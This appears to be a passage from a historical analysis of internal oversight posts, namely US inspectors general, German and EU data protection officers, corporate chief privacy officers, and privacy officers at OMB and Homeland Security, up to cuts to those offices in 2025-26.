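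The offices have shrunk since then. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a Washington research group, reported in November that most of the posts emptied in January had been vacant for more than eight months. The administration also withheld money for the inspectors general's council, and its moves worried lawmakers from both parties, according to *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* (Newhouse, 2025). *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that the average office in a Cabinet department was 19 per cent smaller than at the end of 2024. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) described cancelled reports and deleted web pages.

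The posts still exist, and *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (Wilhelm, 2026) counts 70 of them. In the first week of December 2026, Senate committees held hearings or votes on six nominees, according to *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026), a post on Bureaucracy Times, a small blog on federal administration. Democrats take over the Senate in January. The nominees' agencies include Housing, Interior and NASA, the three where Dempsey and Brown served in 1981. One nominee helped write the chapter on managing the bureaucracy in Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term.

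### What the first twelve settled

The best-known precedent from these offices is that inspectors general stay on when the presidency changes, as the first holders intended. The law did not require this, since a president could remove an inspector general at any time by stating a reason. Most other presidential appointees do leave. Five presidents in a row, from Clinton to Biden, kept the practice on taking office. It then failed the fourth check, as presidential restraint towards the nuclear commissioners did in the same year.

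The first holders deserve only part of the credit for the decades the precedent lasted. Reagan ignored their intention to stay, and Fountain's hearings made a general dismissal embarrassing enough for later presidents to avoid. Dempsey, Brown and the other four helped by showing that an inspector general could work for either party. In 1981 the law required only that the president give reasons, yet half of those dismissed returned within months. By 2025 the law required notice and detailed reasons, and a court found that the president had broken it, but the court could not reinstate anyone. Codification made the breach easier to prove but did not replace the pressure that Fountain and his Republican colleagues had applied.

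Counting convictions fails the first check because the 1978 Act required it. Counting dollars was partly a choice, although the Act's emphasis on savings and Reagan's public promises to prosecute every cheat left little doubt about what presidents and Congress wanted. According to The Washington Times (2009), Reagan's press secretary, James Brady, said the president was looking for people "meaner than a junkyard dog". Knowles and Muellenberg had argued against judging the offices by such totals, but their successors published them anyway. If the offices settled into the habit that Light described, the first officeholders were not the main cause.

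Inspectors general having their own lawyers is a less famous precedent, but it passes the checks better. The Act did not provide for such lawyers, and before 1978 agency lawyers had sometimes delayed fraud cases for months. Bass set up her own legal office at Commerce. Boucher copied it at the Small Business Administration, so that his staff no longer depended on the agency's general counsel. Other offices relied on their agency's lawyers for years. In 2008 Congress required every inspector general to take legal advice from a counsel who reported to an inspector general. It is unclear how hard agencies fought the change, and Bass and Boucher were both lawyers who would naturally have wanted their own counsel. Still, the Act did not require these offices, no scandal had forced their creation, and the 2008 law follows their arrangement.

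## The first privacy and data protection officers inside companies, from 1977

An inspector general who meets resistance inside an agency can take the matter to Congress, but a company's privacy officer usually has no such outlet and works for an employer that can overrule the officer or abolish the post. A 1977 German federal law required many companies to appoint a data protection officer and protected the officer from reprisals. American companies began appointing chief privacy officers in the 1990s with no general legal duty to do so, and each company decided how much authority its officer had.

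### Germany's compulsory officers

The 1977 law covered a company if at least five employees regularly processed personal data by computer, or at least 20 did so by other means, such as card files. The officer reported directly to the owner or the board and took no instructions on how to apply the law. The company could not penalise the officer for doing the job. Later amendments limited the grounds for withdrawing the appointment, and from 2009 they also protected the officer's employment contract.

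*Privacy in Europe* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2013) contrasts Germany's approach with that of France, where companies had to register their files with a national regulator that wrote detailed rules. Germany left more of the work to the companies and put an officer inside each one to check it. The officer could consult the state supervisor, but management decided whether to follow the officer's advice.

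No individual stands out as the first German officer, because the law required companies across the country to appoint one at about the same time. The officers had an association from the start, the German Association for Data Protection and Data Security, founded in 1976. It aims to make state supervision unnecessary as far as possible.

Legal protection alone did not make the officers powerful. In interviews between 2010 and 2012, German officers told Bamberger and Mulligan that regulators rarely enforced the duty to appoint an officer. One guessed that more than half of companies had no officer, and that the fine would probably be about €10,000 if a data leak brought in the authorities. Other companies appointed an outsider, whom they could drop by ending a contract. The strong protection for employees gave some companies a reason to do this.

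The officers said that their authority had grown mainly because of scandals and new laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches. In 2008, for example, Deutsche Telekom admitted that it had searched telephone records to find out who was talking to journalists. Boards paid attention once a failure could damage the brand. One officer trained about 70 senior people in person, including every board member. At another company, the board debated whether to apply European privacy standards in countries without privacy laws, which some members thought would harm the business. The chief executive asked how the company could justify treating a customer in Nigeria with less respect than one in Austria. The duty to appoint an officer had hardly changed during this period, so it cannot explain their growing authority on its own, though several officers said it gave them a standard to appeal to.

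### The first American chief privacy officers

Three people have a claim to be the first chief privacy officer in an American company. Jennifer Barrett, later Jennifer Barrett Glasgow, has the earliest claim. She worked for Acxiom, an Arkansas company that collects and sells information about consumers. In 1991 Acxiom had just bought a firm with a large store of such information and needed to learn how to sell it acceptably. According to iTnews' *The path of privacy*, Acxiom asked her to look at "this thing called privacy", and she expected the project to last 12 to 18 months but still had the job almost 20 years later.

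Barrett described that first year in *10 in 2010 a chat with Jennifer Barrett* (2010), an interview for the IAPP, the profession's association. She held the role alongside another job, and it took up about a quarter of her time. She worked mostly on improving the marketing industry's voluntary guidelines for telephone and postal advertising. Both accounts are recollections from about two decades later, so they are better evidence that she did the work in 1991 than that Acxiom already used the title.

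Ray Everett-Church became chief privacy officer in 1999 at AllAdvantage, an internet company that paid people to look at advertisements. CircleID's *Ray Everett-Church* describes him as the first corporate chief privacy officer, while a later biography, Stanford Law School's *Ray Everett*, describes him as "one of the world's first". He may well have been the first person a company appointed with that title, but Barrett had already been doing similar work for eight years.

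Harriet Pearson had handled privacy policy at IBM since 1996 and became its chief privacy officer in November 2000. IAPP's *A conversation with privacy pioneer Harriet Pearson* describes her as the first chief privacy officer in the Fortune 500. She was not the first in American business. Marshall's *The Emerging CPO* reported an estimate that roughly 100 companies, mostly online businesses, had named privacy officers by about then. IBM was the largest company to have done so, which made the post look normal for an established corporation.

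These officers had duties but little formal power. Pearson was to bring together IBM's privacy work in research, marketing and sales, coordinate its privacy products and make sure the company obeyed the law, according to CIOL's *IBM appoints chief privacy officer* (2000). No general US law gave any of the three a protected term, a right to report outside the company or the power to stop a product. Barrett recalled having nearly one boss for every year in the job.

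Companies also had commercial reasons to create the post. IBM created its post when many people feared that privacy worries would hold back online shopping. Gordon (2000) suggested in a radio report, *IBM appoints a chief privacy officer*, that the industry was getting serious about personal data, "or at least giving the appearance of doing so". DoubleClick, an online advertising company, built up its privacy team in 2000 during a public outcry over its plan to link people's browsing records to their names. ChoicePoint, which sold personal data, named a privacy officer in 2005 after identity thieves had tricked it into selling them the records of more than 140,000 people. A Datamation columnist who had helped create an early privacy officer post reacted to ChoicePoint's announcement with both shock and pride.

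### An association spreads the job

Holders of a public office mostly pass their habits on to their successors. Company privacy officers could also pass theirs on to privacy officers at other companies, because they built a profession early. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) dates from 2000, and Pearson and Everett-Church sat on its founding board. In 2004 it began to offer an examination and certificate in privacy law and practice, so a company with no experience of the job could hire someone whom others in the field had tested.

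Privacy staff also moved between companies. IAPP's *DoubleClick* (2012) traces several careers to the DoubleClick team led by Jules Polonetsky, who came from New York City's consumer affairs department. Nuala O'Connor Kelly, a member of that team, later became the first chief privacy officer of the Department of Homeland Security and then led privacy at General Electric.

Officers in competing companies shared more than competitors usually do. They told Bamberger and Mulligan that privacy had little to do with competition and that good practice benefited the whole industry. One officer relied on lessons from better-funded programmes, such as Microsoft's, saying that nobody would approve $500,000 for a research project in so obscure a field.

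Researchers and the association also described the job in ways that others could copy. Kayworth, Brocato and Whitten interviewed officers at three large firms for *What is a Chief Privacy Officer?* (2005) and sorted their work into standard management roles, such as monitoring, speaking for the company and liaising with outsiders. The association surveyed its members' pay, titles and reporting lines, so a company creating a post could look up where others had put theirs. IAPP's *2011 Salary Report* found that half of privacy leaders reported to the top executive or to someone who did, and that 63 per cent of privacy functions belonged to the legal or compliance department.

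Legal pressure, as well as example, helped the profession grow. Federal health privacy rules required most hospitals and health insurers to designate a privacy official by 2003. State laws on data breaches and the Federal Trade Commission's cases against companies that misused data added to the demand. The association expected to have 25,000 members by the end of 2015, according to IAPP and EY's *IAPP-EY Annual Privacy Governance Report 2015* (2015). It would probably have been much smaller without these laws, but they contained little guidance on how to organise a privacy office, which the early members helped to provide.

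### What the interview studies found

In 1994 a study of seven American companies by the management scholar Jeff Smith found that executives neglected privacy and left it to middle managers. The next sustained study, Bamberger and Mulligan's *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, came 15 years later. They interviewed chief privacy officers whom academics, lawyers, regulators, advocates and journalists had identified as the people their peers looked to for best practice. According to Mondaq's *Minding the gap*, their study covered nine companies.

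The two scholars then extended the project to Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. By 2013 they had done more than 60 interviews, most lasting about two hours. When they discussed their 2015 book with Solove, a law professor, they put the total at more than 100, including interviews with engineers, regulators and outside privacy experts. They also read internal policies and organisation charts.

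The leading American officers sat in senior management and met the board. Executives deferred to them because the law was vague and customers' expectations kept changing. One recalled being told to build "a wonderful privacy program" and to explain what that meant. They spent about half their time outside the company, with regulators, advocates and other officers. They also shared the work across the company. One had 20 full-time privacy staff and 300 more employees who handled privacy within their own business units, so that someone could raise a problem while a product was still being designed.

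The leading German officers had similar access to the board and similar networks of trained staff to their American counterparts, although Bamberger and Mulligan had expected the contrast in the laws to make their work very different. German law described the officer as an internal adviser, but one officer estimated spending 40 to 50 per cent of the time on outside contacts. French, Spanish and British officers had lower rank and less say in business decisions, and those in France and Spain mostly checked that the company had met formal requirements.

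They think this is because regulators in Germany and the United States left companies to work out what good privacy practice required. Companies therefore needed someone who knew, and that person gained influence. In France and Spain the regulator supplied detailed answers, so companies needed only someone to follow them. One French officer with experience in other countries thought that Germans saw compliance as a process, while the French and Spanish tied it to formal results. This would explain why German officers said they could comply fully and French and Spanish officers often said they could not.

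These studies are good evidence of what an influential privacy officer can do, but not of how common such officers are. Asking experts to name leaders selects the successes, much as a history of surviving agencies does. Bamberger and Mulligan say they did not mean their results to apply to companies in general. The officers were also describing their own importance, although the scholars checked their accounts against company documents and talked to other staff.

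### The objection that the posts are symbolic

The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to laws against race and sex discrimination. The laws were vague, and compliance staff usually interpreted them as a risk to the employer. To reduce that risk, many employers created policies, training and diversity offices, which others copied. Courts and regulators eventually accepted these as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law, whether or not they reduced discrimination. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, because the organisations that a law is meant to control end up shaping what it means.

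In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, the legal scholar Waldman (2020) argued that the same thing was happening to privacy. Eleven of the 13 compliance professionals he asked agreed with a colleague's remark that "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". He also examined an assessment of Google's privacy programme that the Federal Trade Commission had required under a 2011 settlement. The outside assessor concluded that the programme was working, but cited Google's own statements as evidence. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that work could go ahead because the privacy team had "checked the boxes".

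In an earlier study, *Designing Without Privacy*, Waldman (2018) tested how far the influence of privacy officers reached. He interviewed nearly 80 engineers and other technologists and 14 lawyers in private firms in 2016 and 2017. Many of the engineers thought privacy meant either telling users how a company would use their data or encrypting it. Few remembered ever discussing a design with a privacy officer or a lawyer. If engineers build products without hearing from the privacy officer, the officer's access to the board may make little difference to users. Waldman warned that his interviewees did not represent all engineers, since he, like the scholars he was answering, had found some of them through personal recommendations.

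Much of the reply to this objection is in Bamberger and Mulligan's earlier work. They welcomed making privacy part of ordinary management, which Waldman distrusts. They argued that a manager who must count privacy among a project's risks will consider it from the start, while a lawyer who reviews the finished product can seldom get it redesigned. They also told Solove about Yahoo, which in 2004 gave the Chinese government information that led to the imprisonment of journalist Shi Tao. Some years later, the company fought US demands for customer data in a secret court. They said that American law had not changed, but that Yahoo had given its privacy staff more power and resources. Yahoo had also been through a congressional hearing and lawsuits, so the staff were probably not the only reason for the change.

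The two sides disagree most about vague law. Bamberger and Mulligan argue that it forces companies to develop real expertise, while detailed rules encourage box-ticking. Waldman thinks vagueness lets companies define their duties to suit themselves, although he agrees that rules about procedure invite paperwork. He also accepts that many privacy officers work hard for users, and he found that companies that had faced strong action from regulators were better at building privacy into their products. Neither side measured whether companies with powerful officers collected less data or harmed fewer people, and that evidence would settle the argument.

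A later American case supports parts of both arguments. Facebook had employed a chief privacy officer since 2005, but an outside developer still harvested data on up to 87 million users, and the data reached the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined the company $5 billion and ordered it to appoint privacy compliance officers whom only a new board committee, not the chief executive, could remove. The order gave these officers some of the protection from removal that German law had long provided.

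### How the EU adopted the German model

The EU's 1995 data protection directive let countries excuse companies that appointed an independent officer, on the German model, from registering their files with the regulator. France introduced a voluntary post in 2004. In 2012 the European Commission proposed requiring an officer at companies with at least 250 employees, but member states' governments preferred to let each country decide.

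As a compromise, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an officer in public authorities and in organisations whose core activities involve regular, large-scale monitoring of people or large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health records. Countries may extend this requirement, and Germany kept its own wider rule.

The protections closely follow the German ones. The organisation must involve the officer early in all data protection matters and provide the necessary resources. It may not instruct the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports to the highest level of management and acts as the regulator's contact. An officer may have other duties only if they do not create a conflict of interest. Regulators can fine an organisation that breaks these rules up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover,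 whichever is higher, which is much larger than the old German fines. In 2019 the IAPP estimated that 500,000 organisations had registered officers in Europe.

Leistritz, a German engineering group, dismissed its in-house data protection officer in 2018, less than six months after her appointment, because it wanted to contract the work out. German law allowed dismissal only for serious cause, even when the reason had nothing to do with data protection. The company argued that this went further than EU law permitted. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice upheld the German rule, but added that national rules must not prevent the dismissal of an officer who lacks the necessary skills or fails to do the job.

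X-Fab Dresden, a chip manufacturer, removed its data protection officer because he also chaired the works council, which represents employees. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a conflict exists if the officer's other job involves deciding why or how the organisation processes personal data, since the officer would be checking their own decisions. It left national courts to examine each case, and Germany's Federal Labour Court decided that the chair of a works council generally could not hold both roles. Regulators had already applied similar reasoning to managers. In 2020 the Belgian authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit.

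In 2023, 25 supervisory authorities questioned organisations and their officers and received more than 17,000 replies. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the authorities together, published the results in January 2024. Most officers said they had the skills and resources they needed and received no instructions about their work. The authorities also found organisations that had not appointed an officer when they should have, officers with too little time or money, and officers whose other duties put their independence at risk. The favourable answers may be too positive, because organisations and officers were reporting on themselves to their own regulator. But the survey reached far beyond the industry leaders Bamberger and Mulligan had interviewed, and it suggests that both strong officers and officers in name only are common.

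Germany may now narrow the duty it pioneered. On 4 December 2025 the chancellor and the state premiers agreed to abolish the national requirement for companies to appoint a data protection officer and rely on the GDPR alone. Since 2019 the requirement had applied to companies with at least 20 employees who regularly process personal data by computer. Without it, many medium-sized firms whose main business is not data would no longer need an officer. The officers' professional association, BvD, objected in *Stellungnahme zur Streichung der DSB Benennung* (2025) that companies would keep all their other duties but would have to pay lawyers for advice. Its members' jobs are at stake, but it is right that the other duties would remain. The plan requires a change in federal law, and Lobbyregister's *Novellierung BDSG mit Blick auf Datenschutzbeauftragte* (2025) shows that the association was still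 lobbying on it in July 2026.

### How much the first company officers decided

The independence of German officers fails the first of the four checks because the 1977 law required it. When the EU extended the German model, it copied the statute more than any officer's way of doing the job. The leading officers later gained influence that the statute did not give them, but they credited it to scandals and publicity.

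At least outside health care, American companies could choose whether to appoint a chief privacy officer, and large ones went without for years, so the first two checks favour the early holders. The evidence on successors is patchier. AllAdvantage closed in 2001, which ended Everett-Church's post. IBM kept the post when Pearson left and made Christina Peters, who had joined Pearson's unit in 2010, its second chief privacy officer, according to International Business Times' *IBM Names Peters New Chief Privacy Officer*. IAPP's *Acxiom strengthens its privacy leadership* (2005) reported that Barrett's single part-time post at Acxiom had grown into a global role with regional deputies. A later chief privacy officer, Jordan Abbott, has worked on data protection there since 2001 and now also advises on AI, according to IAPP's *Jordan Abbott*. Both companies therefore promoted people who had learned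 the job while the first holder was still there, which is how imprinting usually works. Elsewhere it was often too early to tell. In the 2015 survey by IAPP and EY, just under a quarter of nearly 800 respondents had created their organisation's privacy programme themselves.

Privacy officers have also worked with outsiders since the first ones were appointed. Barrett was helping to write industry guidelines in 1991, and the American officers interviewed two decades later still spent about half their time outside their companies. But German officers developed much the same habit, though their law did not require it. Either the example spread across the Atlantic through the profession, or public scrutiny led officers in both countries to do the same.

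The association has a stronger claim to be a precedent set by the first holders. No law required competing companies to share their privacy practices or certify one another's staff, and the founders' choice to do so has lasted more than 25 years. It also helped the model survive when individual companies closed, since Everett-Church and others took the model with them. But Edelman's theory adds a complication, because a profession can spread empty procedures as efficiently as useful ones.

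The fourth check, survival against opposition, is the hardest for the American posts to pass. Few people campaign against chief privacy officers, but a company can quietly merge the job into another one. *The chief privacy officer's new priorities* (Spencer Stuart, 2025) reported that companies were moving away from highly specialised privacy leaders. When the job goes to someone who already has several others, it starts to resemble Barrett's, which she did in a quarter of her time.

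## The first chief privacy officers in the US government, from 1999

In 1999 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the part of the White House that reviews other agencies' spending and draft rules, made the law professor Peter Swire its Chief Counselor for Privacy. He was the first person to coordinate privacy policy across the US government. No statute created the post, so it was no more secure than a company privacy officer's job, which lasted only as long as the employer wanted. Swire held the post for about two years, and the next administration left it empty.

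### Peter Swire at the budget office

Federal agencies already had "Privacy Act officers". The Privacy Act of 1974 required agencies to announce what files they kept on people and to let people see their own, and agencies gave much of this work to these officers. James Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told a hearing printed as the House Judiciary Committee's *Privacy in the Hands of the Government* (2004) that they were often mid-level staff, some of them part-time, who spent much of their day answering requests for records. He said colleagues tended to bring them into a project at the last minute to write the notice the Act required. In May 1998 President Clinton told every agency to put a senior official in charge of privacy policy.

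Swire could influence many agencies at once from OMB. Sally Katzen, a senior OMB official who helped choose him, recalled that he worked on encryption, medical records, the use of Social Security numbers and genetic discrimination in federal hiring. He also got agencies to post privacy notices on their websites. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) reports that he saw OMB's routine reviews as a critical point for setting privacy policy across the government. He thought a political appointee could argue for privacy more effectively than a civil servant, because the disputes were partly political.

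But political appointees usually leave with their president. Many of the senior privacy officials agencies had named under Clinton's order were also political appointees, and they left in 2001. That April, advocacy groups and academics urged the Bush administration to fill Swire's post. Instead, OMB gave the work to a policy analyst, who had too little authority to challenge an agency without support from above.

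Katzen, who had helped to create the original post and so was not neutral, asked Congress in 2004 and again in 2006 to restore it by statute. James Gilmore, a former governor of Virginia, feared that separate privacy officers in every department would make conflicting rulings, and she answered that one official at OMB could resolve the conflicts. Chris Cannon, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee, disagreed because he thought young OMB staff would end up instructing people who knew their own programmes far better. Congress did not restore the post. In 2016 President Obama set up a council of agency privacy officials under OMB's leadership, again without a statute.

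Two policies from Swire's time outlasted his post because Congress wrote them into law. The E-Government Act of 2002 required privacy notices on agency websites, and a spending act for 2005 required agencies to have a senior privacy official.

The tax service had meanwhile developed a more influential practice. Congressional hearings in the late 1990s exposed serious privacy abuses by its staff, and it appointed Peggy Irving as its "Privacy Advocate". She adopted the privacy impact assessment, a written study of a planned system's privacy risks and how its designers will reduce them. Officials in New Zealand and Canada had pioneered such studies in the 1990s, and Irving drew on the Canadian version. A council of federal chief information officers recommended her model to other agencies, and the 2002 Act required these assessments for new systems that hold personal data.

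OMB's detailed instructions require an agency to identify the threats to privacy, compare alternatives, explain how it will reduce each risk, justify the final design and list what it changed as a result. The duty took effect in April 2003, but OMB did not issue the instructions until late September. It also encouraged agencies to hold back finished assessments until they had settled their budgets, when outsiders could no longer influence the purchase. Bamberger and Mulligan take this as evidence that privacy had little priority at OMB once Swire's post was empty.

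### Nuala O'Connor Kelly's choices at Homeland Security

The next post was the first of its kind required by federal law. The Homeland Security Act of 2002 merged 22 agencies into a department of more than 180,000 employees and required its secretary to appoint a senior official for privacy. Members of both parties on Cannon's subcommittee had pressed for the post, while Katzen recalled that the Bush administration had at first given it little support. The privacy officer had to make sure that new technology did not erode privacy, check compliance with the Privacy Act, assess the department's proposed rules and report to Congress every year. The Act did not set a term of office, limit the secretary's power to remove the officer or set the size of the officer's staff.

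Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, appointed Nuala O'Connor Kelly as the department's chief privacy officer on 16 April 2003. She had managed privacy at DoubleClick, an online advertising company, and then at the Department of Commerce, so both industry and advocacy groups knew her. She had come to the United States from Northern Ireland as a child, and the attacks of September 2001 had injured a member of her family. She argued in *Swearing-In Ceremony Remarks of Nuala O'Connor Kelly* (2003) that no organisation could add privacy later, so her department had to build it into its culture and structure from the start.

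O'Connor Kelly's most consequential decision, made with Ridge's support, was to read the reporting clause as both a right and a duty to address Congress directly. The Act listed "preparing a report to Congress on an annual basis" among the officer's duties but did not specify whether the officer would send the report or first submit it to the secretary and OMB for approval, as agencies normally do with documents for Congress. Congress was clearer when it created a separate privacy board in 2004 and ordered the board itself to report. O'Connor Kelly applied the same reasoning to the press and the public, even when her findings embarrassed the department. Her colleagues knew that she could take a dispute outside the department.

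She also argued that neither the secretary nor OMB should edit what her office wrote. Bamberger and Mulligan report that she kept the department and the White House from controlling the content of her reports and privacy impact assessments. The exception was her annual report, which went through a review even though it was the only report the clause mentioned. Much of this account comes from a June 2007 telephone interview with her, and the people who wanted to make the edits might have described it differently.

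O'Connor Kelly then placed privacy officers inside the operating divisions and some sensitive programmes. Her written instructions required the office planning a new system to write the first draft of its privacy assessment, and her headquarters staff reviewed every assessment. She told Congress that a good assessment took a lot of staff time. But the process required the people designing a system to think about privacy before they had finished it.

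In most agencies the privacy office had grown out of the office that handled records requests. O'Connor Kelly instead hired specialists from outside the department. Maureen Cooney, her chief of staff, had worked on international privacy at the Federal Trade Commission. Peter Sand, who directed privacy technology, had been chief privacy officer for Pennsylvania's attorney general, and Rebecca Richards came from TRUSTe, which certified companies' privacy practices. They brought contacts in a profession that was still working out its standards. O'Connor Kelly's office still took on records work in the summer of 2003, when Ridge put her in charge of freedom of information requests.

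Finally, she asked Ridge for an outside advisory committee, which the department chartered in April 2004. All but one of the members came from business, the defence sector and universities instead of advocacy groups, so officials found it harder to dismiss them as opponents. The committee chose its own subjects and questioned officials from across the department at quarterly meetings.

Two disputes tested her influence. The department was planning CAPPS II, a system for screening airline passengers, and O'Connor Kelly inherited a public notice about it that Katzen called "dreadful". She replaced it with a much fuller one, but the new notice also allowed officials to use the data against any violation of criminal or immigration law, while the original aim had been to find only terrorists. In the second dispute, the airline JetBlue had given a defence contractor the travel records of about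 a million passengers. O'Connor Kelly opened an inquiry into whether department employees had broken the law, and in February 2004 she was still collecting documents. She could not compel anyone outside the department to provide them.

Katzen told the same hearing that nobody could yet know how O'Connor Kelly would do in a direct conflict with a programme office. She said effectiveness depended on an assertive officeholder and support from the top. O'Connor Kelly was assertive and had Ridge's support, which makes it hard to separate her contribution from his.

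### Two departments and one kind of chip

Bamberger and Mulligan studied the effect of such an officer by comparing two departments with the same legal duty to assess privacy risks, State and Homeland Security. Both planned to put radio frequency identification chips in travel documents. A scanner can read such a chip by radio without touching the document, so a stranger with the right equipment might be able to collect its data.

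State wanted a chip in every new US passport, holding the printed details and a digital photograph. Its published assessment ran to seven paragraphs, about a page and a half, and did not mention the radio chip, any risks or any tests. The proposed rule of February 2005 rejected encryption because the chip would hold only what was already visible on the passport's data page. But people can see that page only when the passport is open, whereas a hidden reader might pick out an American in a crowd from a closed passport. Documents State later released show that its officials discussed such secret reading in January 2003. The officials asked for tests only in February 2005, several months after completing the assessment.

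After public criticism, State added shielding material to the passport cover, a code that unlocked the data only for authorised readers, and encryption. The new passport came out a year late. State did not reconsider whether a radio chip was the right choice.

Homeland Security planned to put tags in the form that foreign visitors carried, to record when they crossed a land border. Each tag would hold only a number, which officials would use to look up the visitor in US-VISIT, the department's system for tracking arrivals and departures. The department's assessments of US-VISIT described how data would move through it, charted threats and countermeasures, and explained the design. Bamberger and Mulligan give their length as 48 pages in one place and as 8 and 33 pages in another. O'Connor Kelly also met privacy and immigration groups, and later assessments reflected some of their concerns.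 She did not have to do any of this, because OMB let agencies decide whether to assess systems that held data about foreigners.

Dempsey praised the first US-VISIT assessment but pointed out that it appeared when the department was already starting the programme, too late for public comments to change much. He also found it vague about how long the department would keep the data and how visitors could correct mistakes.

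Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the contrast to O'Connor Kelly's rank and independence, her expert staff and unit officers, and the outside committee. At State, the assistant secretary for administration was responsible for privacy along with many other duties. He left in 2005 to become an ambassador, and the job then stayed vacant for more than a year.

The dates weaken part of this explanation. The article cites US-VISIT assessments from January and about August 2004. It traces the radio tags to a later law, and the department's feasibility study of them appeared in January 2005, so it is unclear how much of the assessments' length was due to the tags. The department did not name the outside committee's members until February 2005, too late for them to have influenced either assessment.

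The two departments also differed in too many ways for the comparison to isolate one cause. Homeland Security was new, so O'Connor Kelly did not have to change decades of habit. It was also under intense public suspicion, was legally required to have a privacy officer, and was led by a secretary who supported her. None of this was true of State. Even if Homeland Security's privacy office did cause the difference, the comparison cannot show whether another competent person in the same post would have done as well.

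US-VISIT was also not typical of the department. In 2006, the year after O'Connor Kelly left, Homeland Security had no complete, current assessment for 76 per cent of the systems that needed one, one of the worst results in the government, according to OMB. State reported a rate of 151 per cent, which is impossible and resulted from differences in how agencies counted. Government auditors also found that Homeland Security had built a data-mining tool without assessing its privacy risks.

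The length of an assessment is also a poor measure of protection. The State Department's passports ended up with encryption even though its assessment was short. Homeland Security abandoned its tags in February 2007 because they could not show that the person leaving was the same person who had arrived. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the scrutiny that began with the assessments contributed to this decision, but the tags had also performed badly in tests.

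Their comparison with environmental law is more persuasive. Congress roughly modelled the privacy assessments on the environmental impact statements that federal agencies have had to write since 1969. Many agencies resisted writing the statements until a White House council issued detailed rules and judges began to halt projects. By 2008 nobody had challenged a privacy assessment in court, and OMB was doing little to enforce the requirement. O'Connor Kelly therefore had to create her own outside pressure, which was easy to lose after she and Ridge left.

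### A vacancy, a new law and a legal opinion

Ridge left in early 2005. His successor, Michael Chertoff, set up a central policy office under Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency. The new office took some authority away from the privacy office. O'Connor Kelly resigned that September. The department took ten months to replace her, and Maureen Cooney served as acting officer in the meantime.

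At a hearing in May 2006, printed by the House Judiciary Committee (2006), Katzen said that raising privacy objections was hard enough for a permanent official and much harder for an acting one. Cooney nevertheless kept much of the office's work going. Her staff had just sent Congress a report on how airline no-fly lists affected privacy. Their review of how the border agency handled data on European passengers had also led the agency to change some procedures. Cooney testified that new programmes could not receive funding unless they met privacy requirements, although the figures for 2006 suggest many older systems escaped this check.

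O'Connor Kelly's model also spread to other departments. Congress created a similar post at the Department of Justice in January 2006, and its first holder, Jane Horvath, used parts of Homeland Security's forms for her own assessments.

Hugo Teufel, a government lawyer, became Homeland Security's second permanent privacy officer in July 2006. Bamberger and Mulligan describe him as less assertive, with weaker ties to the privacy profession and little experience beyond the Privacy Act and records requests. His record was better than this suggests. In January 2007 he made it department policy to give foreigners some Privacy Act protections when their data was in the same files as Americans', extending the approach O'Connor Kelly had taken with US-VISIT. President Trump ended that policy with an executive order in January 2017.

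Meanwhile, Congress and the White House disagreed about the reporting clause. In October 2006 Congress barred the department from spending money to alter or delay the privacy officer's annual report. President Bush signed the bill but said he would interpret the restriction in line with his constitutional power to supervise the executive branch.

In August 2007 Congress went further and wrote much of O'Connor Kelly's reading into law. An act carrying out recommendations of the 9/11 Commission let the privacy officer see all the department's records and conduct investigations. With the secretary's approval, the officer could also subpoena people outside the government. A secretary who removed or transferred the officer had to notify Congress promptly and give reasons. The officer was to send reports directly to Congress "without any prior comment or amendment" by the department or OMB. The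 same act required several other departments, including State, Defense and the Treasury, to name senior officers for privacy and civil liberties.

In January 2008 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies normally treat as binding, concluded that the reporting clause could not prevent officials acting for the president from reviewing the reports and, where necessary, insisting on changes. Its reasoning closely resembled the department's 1977 objection to letting inspectors general report to Congress unedited. Presidents came to accept unedited reports from inspectors general, who have large staffs and supporters on many committees. The privacy officer had fewer allies, and no court ruled on the question. It is hard to tell how often officials used the power, because changes that an officer accepts to a draft leave no public trace.

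### The department in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security cut the staff of several internal oversight offices, including those for civil rights and for immigration detention. WOLA's *Denouncing into the Void*, a report by two human rights groups, called for the department to reverse the cuts immediately. JURIST's *Trump administration confirms Department of Homeland Security oversight office cuts* reported that a department spokesperson, Tricia McLaughlin, defended the cuts, saying the offices had obstructed immigration enforcement and often acted as "internal adversaries". She did not name the privacy office, which also did internal oversight.

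O'Connor Kelly's headquarters staff had reviewed every privacy assessment. According to *WIRED*, the department ended this central review in 2025 and let its operating agencies approve their own systems. The agencies could do this because they had their own privacy officers, as O'Connor Kelly had wanted. But those officers work for the people whose systems they check, and under O'Connor Kelly, headquarters staff had checked their work.

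The next dispute concerned privacy threshold analyses, short forms that describe a new system and help officials decide whether it needs a full privacy impact assessment. The 2002 Act requires agencies to publish full assessments where practicable but does not mention the forms. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which summarises press reports on immigration policy, records that in December 2025 the privacy office ordered staff to label all future forms as drafts. The label was meant to exempt them from release under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets agencies withhold papers that officials write while still deciding.

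The department had some legal support for this. In 2006 a federal judge allowed it to withhold draft assessments of CAPPS II because officials had written them before reaching a decision. But a signed form is much harder to describe as a draft. Lauren Harper, who writes about secrecy for the Freedom of the Press Foundation, pointed out that the department had released such forms before and that other agencies regularly do.

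The department's leaders were especially angry that the border agency gave the news site 404 Media the privacy analysis of Mobile Fortify, an app that immigration officers use to scan people's faces and fingerprints without their consent. The app keeps the data, including data on US citizens, for 15 years. According to Harper, the department then fired the records official who had authorised the release. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project reports that the department removed several career privacy and records officials at the border agency who had objected that the orders were illegal.

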